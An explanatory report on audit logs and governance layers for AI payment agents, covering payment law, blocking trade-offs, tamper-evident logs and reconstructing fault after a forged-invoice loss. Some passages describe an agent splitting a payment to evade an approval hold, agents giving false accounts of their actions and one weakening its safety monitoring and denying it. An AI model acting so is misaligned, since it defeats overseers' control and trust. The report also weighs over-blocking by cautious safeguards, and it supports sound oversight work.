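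Article 79 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called PSD2, requires a payment provider that refuses a payment order to notify its customer at the earliest opportunity. The exception is when another law forbids the notice, as rules against money laundering sometimes do. The provider may not refuse an authorised order that meets all the conditions in the customer's contract, unless another law forbids the payment. In British law, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) has a similar notice rule.

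The governance layer stopped the €12,000 payment before the bank received an order. The manufacturer isn't a payment provider, so Article 79 doesn't require it to notify anyone. If the bank had received the order and refused it, it would have had to notify the manufacturer, as the customer who placed the order, and the problem might have come to light sooner. The supplier would still have depended on the manufacturer to pass the notice on.

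The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive and a regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on both texts on 29 October 2026. Berryman (2026) explained a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that Parliament still had to vote, so neither was law yet. According to Radiocor's *Ue*, the regulation's measures will start to apply 18 to 21 months after publication, so Article 79 will probably govern refusals until at least mid-2028.

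American credit law has stricter rules about what an explanation must contain. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can't explain a denial only by saying that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. A bank whose agent declines loans therefore needs a reason specific to the applicant, such as income too low for the amount requested, and a classifier that returns only "blocked" doesn't give one.

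Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated credit scores that banks used when deciding whether to lend. The EU's Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that supplies a fraud score might be making the decision if its customers almost always follow the score, even if someone at the customer's company formally signs off.

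In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people access to information about automated decisions, entitled her to an intelligible explanation of how the assessor had actually used her data to reach the result. A complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the assessor claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

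Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation even when a person made the final decision, if the firm relied on a high-risk system. The right covers most uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants. Because the EU has postponed its main rules for those systems until December 2027, the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

Most of what a governance layer blocks falls outside all four rules. No bank, borrower or job applicant is involved when the layer stops an agent from deleting a file or paying a company's invoice. The supplier in case B can still claim for late payment under its contract, but that claim doesn't require the manufacturer to explain what its layer did. Any wider duty to explain must come from the firm's own rules or its contracts.

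### Is blocking the safe choice?

Many people would say that a layer in doubt should block. A firm can release a held payment later, but it may never recover money from a thief. The argument depends on how the cost of a wrong block compares with that of a wrong permit. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the firm pays a thief, and *W* the cost of holding a genuine payment. Holding is cheaper on average when

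*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means when *p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*).

If the firm would lose the whole €12,000 to a thief, and a typical wrong hold costs €100 in staff time, the threshold is 100 ÷ 12,100, or about 0.8%, so even a slight suspicion of fraud justifies holding the payment. With case B's cost of €90,000, the threshold is 90,000 ÷ 102,000, or about 88%, and the layer should have released the payment unless the probability of fraud was above that.

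Nobody knew on Friday that the hold would cost €90,000, and such cases are rare. If one wrong hold in a thousand cost that much, the average cost of a wrong hold would rise from €100 to about €190, and the threshold would rise to only 1.6%. Holding suspicious payments therefore remains a reasonable default for the manufacturer. But it doesn't have to treat all its suppliers alike, because it knows which ones can stop the factory and can give the layer that information, as it does with bank details.

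A hold also does more harm the longer it lasts. If somebody had phoned the supplier within an hour, the manufacturer would have lost almost nothing and could still have caught a forgery. The case for blocking when in doubt is therefore strong when the hold is short and somebody will review it, but weak when the hold starts on a Friday evening after everyone has gone home.

In some work, even a short block does harm. Talos argues that a cautious security tool often helps the attacker, because every refused request delays the defender. Releasing a blocked action later helps the firm only if the action is still useful.

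### Why blame produces too many blocks

The calculation changes if a firm holds people answerable only for wrong permits. Suppose the person who sets the manufacturer's thresholds is blamed when a forged invoice goes through, but hears nothing when a genuine one is paid late. For that person *W* is zero, and so is the threshold. The safest policy for their career is to hold any payment that raises the slightest doubt, whatever the delay costs the factory.

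Approvers, by contrast, are under pressure to let payments through, because refusing a payment takes more work than approving it. The people who write the rules do none of that work, so over-blocking is likely to start with them and with security staff. The resulting queue may then lead tired approvers to approve payments without checking them carefully. This prediction is based on incentives, not measurements.

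Vendors also face more pressure over wrong permits than over wrong blocks. Forlini reports that the US government blocked distribution of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, in June 2026 after receiving reports of a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. No comparable penalty followed when Hugging Face couldn't get help with its investigation. Customers can push back against wrong blocks by leaving or refusing to upgrade. A practitioner quoted by SC Media still used an older Claude model for security work because the safeguards on newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. But a vendor may struggle to trace a lost customer to a particular wrong block.

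The manufacturer could correct its own bias by recording both kinds of mistake in euros and having the finance director review them together. Case B would then appear as a €90,000 loss next to case A's €48,000. Rewarding staff simply for releasing payments faster would instead bias them toward releasing payments they should block.

### Getting a wrong block undone

The clerk first needs to know what kind of block it is. A reason code, a short standard label attached to each block, can show who is able to lift it. The manufacturer might use codes like these:

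| Reason code | Who can resolve it |
|---|---|
| Bank details changed | An approver, after ringing the supplier on a known number |
| No rule covers this payment | The policy author |
| Check unavailable | The staff who run the layer |
| Model vendor's safeguard | Nobody at the manufacturer can lift it; the clerk pays by hand or uses another model |

Detailed reasons can also show a fraudster which check to defeat next time. The manufacturer can keep the full code for its staff and tell the supplier only that the payment is waiting to be checked, when somebody will decide, and whom to contact.

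Each hold also needs a deadline for review and a rule for what happens when it passes. Releasing the payment automatically would encourage fraudsters to send forged invoices on Friday evenings, and refusing it automatically would repeat case B. It is better to pass the case to a second person, with a shorter deadline for suppliers that can stop production. The attack on Hugging Face also spread over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that serious warnings reach someone within minutes on any day. A payment to a supplier that could halt the factory might justify waking someone, though few other payments would.

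A deadline achieves little unless the person handling the block can act. The manufacturer therefore needs a named person with the power to override a block, and a deputy for when that person is away. The override should release one payment and leave the rule in place, so that an urgent exception doesn't become permanent. The person should also record a reason, because ten overrides of the same rule in a month suggest that the rule is wrong. Some blocks must have no override, such as those on payments that sanctions law forbids.

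These remedies depend on somebody noticing that a block was wrong, and many wrong blocks never reach anyone who would complain. Talos advises security teams to start by measuring how often their models refuse. That measures how much the layer stops, but not how much of it was legitimate. To estimate that, the manufacturer can pick blocked payments at random each month and check each one with the supplier. If it checks 30 and all were correctly blocked, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than one block in ten is wrong. The sample has to include blocks that nobody challenged, because a review of complaints alone would miss a supplier that stopped delivering without complaining.

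## What a decision log must record

To check a random sample of blocked payments, the manufacturer needs a log of every block, with enough detail to tell whether each one was right. Someone investigating a payment that should have been blocked needs the same detail about the payments that went through. A log that shows only that the agent called the bank at 10:14 is of little use for either task.

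In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues work out what a log needs by starting from the verdict that an auditor has to reach.

### The five parts of a verdict

The verdict can be written as V = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action, *c* is its context, *ν* is whether the action complied with policy, *r* is the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* is the record's protection against tampering. Each part depends on a different property of the record.

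| Part of the verdict | Property the record needs | Verdict in case A |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Action recoverability: enough detail to reconstruct what the agent did | The agent paid €48,000 to an account ending in 7731 |
| Context | Lifecycle coverage: the steps around the action, such as blocks, retries and approvals | First attempt, with no block and no approval |
| Compliance | Policy checkability: enough information to determine whether the action complied | It broke the requirement that a payment wait for a person if the bank details have changed |
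| Responsible party | Responsibility attribution: the whole chain behind the action | Clerk, payment agent, bank's payment service |
| Integrity | Evidence integrity: protection against unnoticed changes | Signed records in an unbroken chain |

A log can list every action and still lack the first property. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields that it records for each one. Suppose an auditor needs the payee, account number, amount, time and result of each of a week's 100 payments. A log that lists all 100 but records only their times scores 100% on the first measure and 20% on the second.

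The properties also depend on one another. An auditor can't rely on anything in a log that someone could have altered, and nobody can check a policy against an approval that the log leaves out. How much of each property is enough depends on the deployer. The paper's formal definition of auditability has seven thresholds, but Nian and colleagues don't give guidance on where to set them. They also have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

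In case A, the chain from the clerk to the bank leaves out whoever wrote the name comparison. The manufacturer's log should therefore also record the version and author of each policy and of each check that supplies facts to a policy.

### Two complete records

The records below cover the forged invoice in case A and the held payment in case B. Suppose that the same faulty check caused the hold in case B. The supplier had started printing a slightly longer company name on its invoices. Because the name no longer matched the one on file, the check reported changed bank details, although the account number was the same.

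| Field | Case A: wrong permit | Case B: wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| Request number and time | 20417; Tuesday 3 November 2026, 10:14 | 20688; Friday 6 November 2026, 16:52 |
| Who instructed | Accounts clerk: "pay this week's invoices" | Accounts clerk: "pay this week's invoices" |
| Agent and model | Payment agent 3.2, model version of September 2026 | The same |
| Agent owner | Head of accounts payable | Head of accounts payable |
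| Tool and arguments | Bank payment service; supplier's name, account ending 7731, €48,000 | Bank payment service; supplier's longer name, account ending 2046, €12,000 |
| Policy version and author | Version 14, financial controller | Version 14, financial controller |
| Rule matched | `approved-supplier` | `bank-details-changed` |
| Facts relied on | `payee_matches_file`: true; `supplier_approved`: true | `payee_matches_file`: false |
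| Source of those facts | Name check 1.0, by the finance software team; list of approved suppliers | Name check 1.0, by the finance software team |
| Account number on file | Ends 5210 | Ends 2046 |
| Outcome | Permitted | Held for an approver |
| Approver | None required | None until Monday 9 November, 08:40, when the finance manager approved |
| Result | Bank confirmed payment at 10:14 | Bank confirmed payment on Monday at 08:41 |

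Existing designs include many of these fields. In Shaw's product, Oathpost, each record holds the details of the call, the result of every rule, the policy version and a unique number that ties the record to the request. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) adds a step for recording the system's assumptions and dependencies at the time of the decision, and another for adding the final result.

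The account number on file is the most useful field in both records. In case A the check reported a match, so without that number the record would look just like the record of an honest payment. Comparing 7731 with 5210 shows that the check was wrong. In case B the two numbers are the same, so the hold was a mistake. A log should therefore keep the values that a check compared as well as its result.

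The log should also show whether a call passed a rule or the layer never applied that rule. When Oathpost loses the service that counts recent calls, it can still decide calls for some roles, and Shaw reports that it marks the affected rules "not evaluated". If it marked them as passed, an investigator would believe the layer had checked them.

Neither record contains the eventual loss. The bank's confirmation looks the same whether the money went to a supplier or a thief.

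### One missing field

Nian and colleagues limit their analysis to rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement for prior approval. Checking the log against such a rule can show that the action complied or that it violated the rule, or it can leave the question undecidable. Their Proposition 1 states that the question is undecidable if the rule needs a field that none of the relevant records contains.

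To put this more formally, let *F* be the set of fields that the rule needs and *R* the set of fields that the log preserves about the relevant steps. A verdict is possible only if

*F* ⊆ *R*,

meaning that every field in *F* is also in *R*. A million more records of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would all lack the same field.

The manufacturer requires prior approval for payments above €50,000. To check compliance with this rule, an auditor needs the amount, the approver, the time of approval and the time of payment. For example, if the bank made a payment of €70,000 at 10:21, the payment complied only if it was approved before then.

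| Approver field in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Finance manager, approved at 10:20 | Complied |
| "None" | Violated |
| No such field | Undecidable |

The last two rows both lack an approver's name, but they mean different things. "None" is evidence that nobody approved the payment. If the field is missing, the finance manager may have approved the payment by email, or nobody may have looked at it. When there is no approver, the layer should always write "none" rather than omit the field.

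The proposition is a little too strict for individual payments. Case A's €48,000 payment complied with this rule whoever approved it, because it was within the limit. The missing field matters once a payment exceeds the limit. Nian and colleagues call the proposition "not a deep result", and its proof follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. It matters in practice because a firm must choose which fields to log before anything goes wrong. Nobody can later recover a field that left no trace anywhere.

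A name and a time in the log don't show that the approver could have stopped the payment. Wang proposes a label to record this. One value means the system could hold the action until a person decided, and another means the evidence arrived only after the action had run. The label would help an investigator decide whether an approver had any real control.

### Blocked attempts and retries

Some logs record only the actions an agent completed. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the email was routine or a way around the policy.

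The same gap could hide a split payment. Suppose the manufacturer's agent tries to pay a supplier €70,000 and the layer holds the call for the finance manager. A minute later the agent pays the same supplier €35,000 twice. A log of completed payments would show only two ordinary transactions, each well under the limit. The log would also need to include the held attempt to show that the agent got around the approval rule.

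To show that, the log has to link the three calls, for example by giving them the same task number. It also has to distinguish a new attempt from a resent request. If the agent's software loses its connection and sends the same request again, Oathpost identifies the repeat by a key attached to the call and returns the stored decision. Without the key, one payment could appear in the log as two attempts.

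Even a detailed log can leave it unclear whether a missing step never happened or the system failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each stage might resolve this, but they treat it as an open problem. According to Shaw, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, takes a stricter approach. It requires a record before any high-risk action runs and a record of each action the layer denies.

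### Making changes visible

After a loss, the people responsible for the log may have a reason to change it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. SHA-256 is a standard way of computing one. Oathpost builds its chain as follows:

1. The layer writes the first record and computes a hash from a fixed starting value and that record.
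2. It writes the second record and computes a hash from the first hash and the second record.
3. It continues in this way, so that each hash depends on every record before it.
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes all the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the stored ones.

In symbols, if *eᵢ* is the *i*-th record and *hᵢ* is its hash, then

*hᵢ* = SHA-256(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*),

where ‖ means that the layer joins the two pieces of data end to end.

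Suppose somebody edits case A's record to show that the finance manager approved the payment. The edited record no longer matches its stored hash. They can replace that hash, but the next record's hash was computed from the old one, so it no longer matches either. To hide the edit, they have to recompute every later hash.

Somebody with full control of the log could alter its records, so some systems use digital signatures. The governance layer signs each record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outsider can then verify the log without relying on the manufacturer's systems, and somebody who alters a record can't sign it again without the secret key.

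Nian and colleagues rank these protections on four levels. The last column adds what each level leaves open.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | None | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The system prevents people from deleting or reordering entries | No hash ties the entries together, so an auditor has to trust the system |
| 2: hash-chained | A change to one entry breaks the links after it | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
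| 3: signed | Outsiders can check signatures on entries or batches | Whoever holds the secret key can sign a false version |

The weakness at level 3 matters in a dispute between the manufacturer and a supplier, because the manufacturer may hold the key to its own log. The manufacturer could reduce this weakness by regularly sending the latest hash to its outside auditor. If anyone later rewrote the earlier records, the chain would no longer produce the hash the auditor kept.

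As Nian and colleagues point out, signing an old log protects it only from the date of the signature. If the manufacturer signs case A's record a week after discovering the fraud, the signature can't show whether anyone changed the record during that week.

### What an intact chain leaves open

A tamper-evident log can still contain false entries. In case A, the incorrect `payee_matches_file: true` would have a valid hash and a valid signature. The chain shows only that nobody has changed the entry since the layer wrote it.

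An intact chain may also be incomplete. If the newest records disappear, the links between the remaining ones are still valid. Shaw demonstrated this by setting Oathpost's database to confirm each record before saving it to disk, and then crashing it. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the layer had already returned, at least one in each run, yet all five chains passed verification.

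The remedy is to save the record before answering the agent. Shaw ran 70 tests with this setting, most with an induced fault such as a crashed database or a full disk, and the log contained all 125,112 decisions the layer returned. Saving first slows the layer down. On Shaw's laptop, one customer could typically get 58.5 decisions a second before delays grew too long. That is plenty for a firm paying a few hundred invoices a day, but it could be too slow for one with thousands of busy agents.

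Other products allow some log entries to be lost. Open Policy Agent, a rule engine that Oathpost also uses, holds its decision logs in memory before uploading them and drops the oldest entries if the memory fills up. A firm that relies on those logs could lose entries during its busiest hours.

Whatever its settings, the layer cannot record a call that never reaches it, such as a payment through the bank's website. Shaw quotes an admission in one of the draft standards that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record.

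The opposite error is to treat every recorded decision as an action that took place. In Shaw's tests, the log contained 287 decisions for which no answer had reached the client. Another 4,548 answers arrived after the two-second limit, when the agent's software normally gives up. If that software fails closed, it refuses those calls, yet the log may list them as allowed. This is why the sample records have separate fields for the outcome and the result. The layer can fill in "permitted" by itself, but it needs the bank's confirmation to record a payment.

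### Aegis: a working example

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a free governance layer that produces records at the highest of the four levels. The layer intercepts each tool call, searches the arguments for signs of an attack, applies the deployer's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It signs each record and links it into a SHA-256 chain.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the paper's test. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all database queries with an "or" condition that resembled a known attack. Over 1,000 calls on a local machine, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this delay, because a language model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to respond.

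The delay is the most persuasive of these results because it removes one common excuse for not keeping proper records. The perfect score is much weaker evidence, because Yuan and colleagues selected the 48 attacks from documented techniques, and Aegis looks for 22 patterns based on techniques of the same kind. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of real ones, catching all 48 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%. Aegis would also have had little chance of catching the forged invoice in case A, since a false account number doesn't look like malicious code. By design, it offers no protection against a call that bypasses its software.

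Nian and colleagues, who include two of Aegis's three creators, use Aegis to show that an auditable system is practical. By their assessment, it directly supports four of the five properties. It records the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, and it logs blocks and approvals as separate events. It only partly supports responsibility attribution, because it records the session and the component that made the call, but not the full chain behind them. If the manufacturer's purchasing agent passed an invoice to its payment agent, the record would identify the payment agent but might not show where the task came from.

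That is a serious gap for a firm trying to establish who should answer for a payment. The deployer can partly close it by passing the clerk's identity and the task number with every call, if each agent and tool in the chain preserves them.

### The gap in the Model Context Protocol

Keeping those details together is harder when the agents and tools come from different vendors. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. MCP doesn't define what every record must contain, though a shared standard would be a natural place to do so.

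The version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) released on 28 July 2026 improved control over access with an extension called Enterprise Managed Authorization (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Duraphe explains in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that the extension lets a company decide centrally which agents may use which systems, much as it does for employees. But Duraphe criticises MCP for still lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging, so a firm may be unable to find out afterwards what an agent did and who authorised it.

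The same release began to retire MCP's Logging feature, which lets a tool's server send messages, such as warnings, to the agent's software. The feature was never an audit trail. Under the new version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Logging*, a request that doesn't specify a level of detail gets no log messages. The feature will keep working until at least 28 July 2027. To replace it, Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends either a program's ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does.

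Neither replacement requires the fields in the sample records. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) argue in *TRACCIA* that raw data of this kind lacks the structure, durability and cryptographic protection that governance evidence needs. They sell a product that adds these, but their point is still valid, because a trace may show that a call took 300 milliseconds without showing which policy allowed it.

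The new release does make a deployer's own logging easier. Each request now carries the tool's name in its header, where a gateway can read it without opening the rest of the message. mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* also describes standard identifiers that let a firm follow one request across several systems. These identifiers could link the clerk's instruction to the bank's response if every system on the way records them.

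MCP's maintainers know about the gap. Their March 2026 roadmap listed audit trails first among the problems companies were running into. The next roadmap, about five months later, made agent identity a priority but didn't mention audit trails. A group of practitioners is exploring a standard format for records of tool calls. Under MCP's published charter, though, the group can only recommend changes, and other groups would have to write them into the standard.

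For the manufacturer, this is mostly an inconvenience, because its own governance layer can record the policy version, the matching rule and the approver regardless of what MCP requires. The lack of a standard will cause more trouble when a payment passes through several vendors' systems and somebody has to combine their logs.

### Full records and privacy

A complete log contains a lot of personal information. The manufacturer's records identify the clerk and the approver, and an invoice from a self-employed supplier may include a home address and a private bank account. The GDPR requires firms to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest recording selectively, redacting, encrypting or storing hashes instead of the data. They haven't established which methods would preserve enough detail for an audit.

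Proposition 1 is a starting point, because it ties each field to a rule that requires it. The manufacturer needs the amount, the account numbers and the approver to check its payment policy. It probably doesn't need the full text of every invoice or the clerk's whole conversation with the agent.

However, cutting the log to the minimum is risky. Before the fraud, someone could reasonably have argued that the log needed only `payee_matches_file`, not the account numbers. Leaving them out would have protected suppliers' data but also removed the evidence that the check was faulty.

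A keyed hash could avoid this choice. The layer would combine each account number with a secret key and store only the resulting code. The same number always produces the same code, so an auditor could see that the account paid and the account on file were different without learning either number. An ordinary hash would be less safe, since someone could compute the codes for likely account numbers and look for a match.

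Deleting a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the manufacturer can keep personal details in a separate file and log only a keyed hash of them, with a different key for each record. When it no longer has a reason or a legal duty to keep the details, it deletes them along with that record's key. The chain can still be verified, but nobody can check that payment against any rule that needs those details.

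Some of the most useful data is also the most intrusive. A record of how long the finance manager had each invoice open could protect the manager from unfair blame by showing that 200 invoices a day left no time for proper checks. It would also let an employer monitor the manager minute by minute. The manufacturer could limit that by using the timings only in investigations and letting the manager see them too.

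## From the log to a finding: reconstructing who did what

Suppose the thief in case A copied a genuine invoice and changed only the account number. The manufacturer still owes the real supplier €48,000, and the supplier asks for it on 26 November 2026, 23 days after the agent paid the thief. The finance director wants to know whose decision let the payment through. To find out, an investigator has to secure the records, put the events in order, test each step against the policy and identify which decision, if made differently, would have changed the outcome.

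### Securing the records

The records come first because some of them won't last, and because several firms hold them.

| Record | Likely holder | Use in case A |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log, policy version 14, code of the name check | Manufacturer | Shows what the check compared and which rule matched |
| Prompts sent to the model and its answers | Model vendor, cloud provider or manufacturer | Shows what the agent read on the forged invoice |
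| Payment order and receiving account | The two banks | Shows where the money went |
| Email with the forged invoice | Manufacturer's email provider | May show who sent it |
| Genuine invoice | Supplier | Shows what the thief changed |

The manufacturer's staff will want to repair the name check the same day. Before they do, the investigator should save the unrepaired check and the supplier's file as it stood, or nobody will be able to rerun the check as it worked on 3 November. The investigator should also copy the agent's session before asking the agent anything, because every question and answer is added to that session.

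The model vendor's copy may disappear soonest. Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. If the payment agent ran under that policy, the investigator would have one week, until 3 December, to secure the vendor's copy. Who holds the data also depends on how the firm bought the model. Anthropic says that when a firm uses Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with that cloud provider.

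Vendors have started to move these records to their customers. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September 2026 and opened a public beta in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that the customer stores prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems scan them there for patterns of misuse across many requests. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the content. When the systems find something suspicious, they send the customer a "Safety Case" without prompts or responses. OpenAI was testing a similar system in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Its customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure or leave it with OpenAI under keys they control.

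Banks and law firms asked for this arrangement because their rules limit who may see certain information. It would also help the manufacturer's investigator, who could read what the agent had read without the vendor's cooperation. But the manufacturer would then hold the only copy, so if the supplier went to court, there would be no vendor's copy to compare it with. A Safety Case wouldn't replace a decision log either, because the monitoring checks for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen credentials, and would probably not flag an agent that paid an ordinary-looking invoice as instructed.

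### What the AI Act requires firms to keep

Three provisions of the EU's AI Act cover logs, all for high-risk systems only. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records they must already keep under financial law.

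These duties start on the same postponed dates as the Act's rules on human oversight, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the kind of system.

The phrase "under their control" matters when several firms hold parts of the record. A deployer whose vendor keeps all the logs may have nothing to retain. If the vendor moves those logs into the deployer's own cloud account, the deployer controls them and has to keep them.

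Article 12 lists minimum contents for log entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A firm with another kind of high-risk system could arguably comply without recording every fact that a rule relied on, and the outcome of case A depends on those facts.

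Paying suppliers probably isn't a high-risk use, so the manufacturer would have no duty under these articles even after 2027. Accounting and tax laws generally require firms to keep invoices and payment records for years, but they don't necessarily cover the governance layer's decisions. Six months would also be a short time to keep logs needed to investigate payment fraud. The manufacturer could lawfully delete a log entry from 3 November 2026 in May 2027, before an auditor found the payment in the 2026 accounts.

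### Rebuilding the order of events

With the records secured, the investigator can build a timeline. In case A it might look like this:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | The finance software team writes name check 1.0 | Code archive |
| August | The financial controller approves policy version 14 | Policy file |
| 2 November, 16:20 | The forged invoice arrives | Email server |
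| 3 November, 10:12 | The clerk tells the agent to pay the week's invoices | Agent's session |
| 10:13 | The agent reads the invoice and matches it to a purchase order | Agent's session |
| 10:14 | The name check reports a match, and the layer permits the payment | Decision log |
| 10:14 | The bank pays the account ending 7731 | Bank statement |

Clocks on different systems can show different times. If the bank's clock runs a minute slow, a payment will appear to precede the layer's permission. Shared reference numbers are a safer way to match entries. If the agent passed request number 20417 to the bank and the bank stored it, the investigator can use that number to match the bank's entry to the layer's. Otherwise the investigator has to match them by amount and account, which is easy for a single payment of €48,000 but could fail for forty identical ones.

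The order of events doesn't show what caused what. Nian and colleagues point out that a typical trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the connection. The manufacturer's log stores the facts behind the layer's decision, so the investigator doesn't have to infer those. But it doesn't show which line of the invoice led the agent to choose an account number.

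In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a design that would leave fewer logs to join. All policy-relevant exchanges between an application's agents, tools and data sources pass through one layer, which enforces the limits and produces the audit records. This helps within a single application but doesn't extend to the bank or the supplier. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how firms could reach a joint verdict when each holds only part of the record. In case A there is also a practical obstacle, because the thief's bank won't tell the manufacturer who owns the account, so the police will have to ask.

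### Finding the decision that would have changed the outcome

The investigator has to use policy version 14, even if the manufacturer has since changed its rules, and check each step against both the rules as the machine applied them and the policy as people wrote it. The payment in case A followed the machine's rules but broke the written policy, so the fault occurred when somebody turned that policy into code.

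Researchers who study failures in teams of AI agents have a formal version of the next step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace one agent's mistaken action with a correct one, adjust the later steps to fit, and call the new run *τ*′. The mistake is decisive if

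*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0.

The definition needs both a mistake and a changed outcome. Applied to the decisions behind case A, it gives this result:

| Decision | Would another choice have stopped the payment? | Was it a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk tells the agent to pay the week's invoices | Yes | No, the instruction was routine |
| The controller sets the limit at €50,000 | Only with a limit below €48,000 | No, the figure was defensible |
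| The software team compares only names | Yes | Yes |
| Whoever launched the agent runs no test with a wrong account number | Yes | Yes |
| Whoever arranged the bank access lets the agent pay any account | Yes, if the bank offered a restriction | Depends on whether the bank offered one |

At least two decisions qualify. Zhang and colleagues would choose the earlier one, which gives each of their test cases a single correct answer. A firm doesn't have to choose just one. The person who skipped the test had a later chance to catch the fault and may have as much to explain as the programmer.

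Their definition also covers only what happens during a run. Both mistakes in case A were made before the clerk's instruction on 3 November. An investigator who read only that morning's records would learn that the name check gave a wrong answer but would find no human error.

### Where the log stops

The log shows that name check 1.0 compared only names, but not why it did. A design document might explain that. If the written instruction was "compare name and account number", the programmer departed from it. If it was only "compare supplier details", its writer left the programmer to guess. Code review comments could show that somebody noticed the problem and let it pass.

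If another firm supplied the check, the contract may state what the check was supposed to do and who had to test it. The manufacturer's launch records should show who declared the agent ready and on what evidence.

Only the people involved can answer some questions, such as whether anyone warned the controller or whether a deadline cut the testing short. After a loss, people tend to remember the danger as more obvious than it was, or their own part in it as smaller. The investigator should interview them separately and give more weight to emails and tickets from before the fraud than to anything written since.

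### The agent's own explanation

The investigator could also ask the payment agent why it paid the thief, but its answer, though fluent, would be weak evidence. A language model has no stored record of the computation that led to its action, so it produces an explanation that fits the conversation. If asked, "Why did you ignore the changed account number?", the agent may well apologise for ignoring it, although nothing shows that it ever compared the new number with the old one.

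The PocketOS agent confessed to breaking a rule that didn't cover what it had done, and the Replit agent said a rollback wouldn't work, but it did. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then denied it.

Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that a dispute over a transaction starts with the questions of who authorised it, within what limits, and what happened. Neely's example of good evidence is a product demonstration by the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent could refund up to $25. An $18 refund went through, and a control outside the model stopped one for $40. The record of that stop doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Neely would require such records when an agent spends money, commits the firm or advises a customer, but not when it only books meetings or drafts summaries.

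An agent's explanation can still be useful as a lead. If the payment agent says it took the account number from the second page of the invoice, the investigator can check that page. Notes the agent wrote before it acted are more useful than an explanation it gives three weeks later, because they can't be a reaction to the accusation. They may still leave out what influenced the action.

### Automated fault-finding

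Reading logs by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent AI systems and asked three experts to identify the agent at fault and the decisive step in each. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers, and they settled some disagreements only by discussing them.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same task to language models. They tried showing a model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

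GPT-5, a newer model, did not do much better when prompted directly. It named the right agent in 44.6% of the same 184 cases and the right step in 16.3%, according to *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026). Specialised methods have since raised the scores. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step-level results among the methods it compares, but all of those methods still found the agent much more often than the step.

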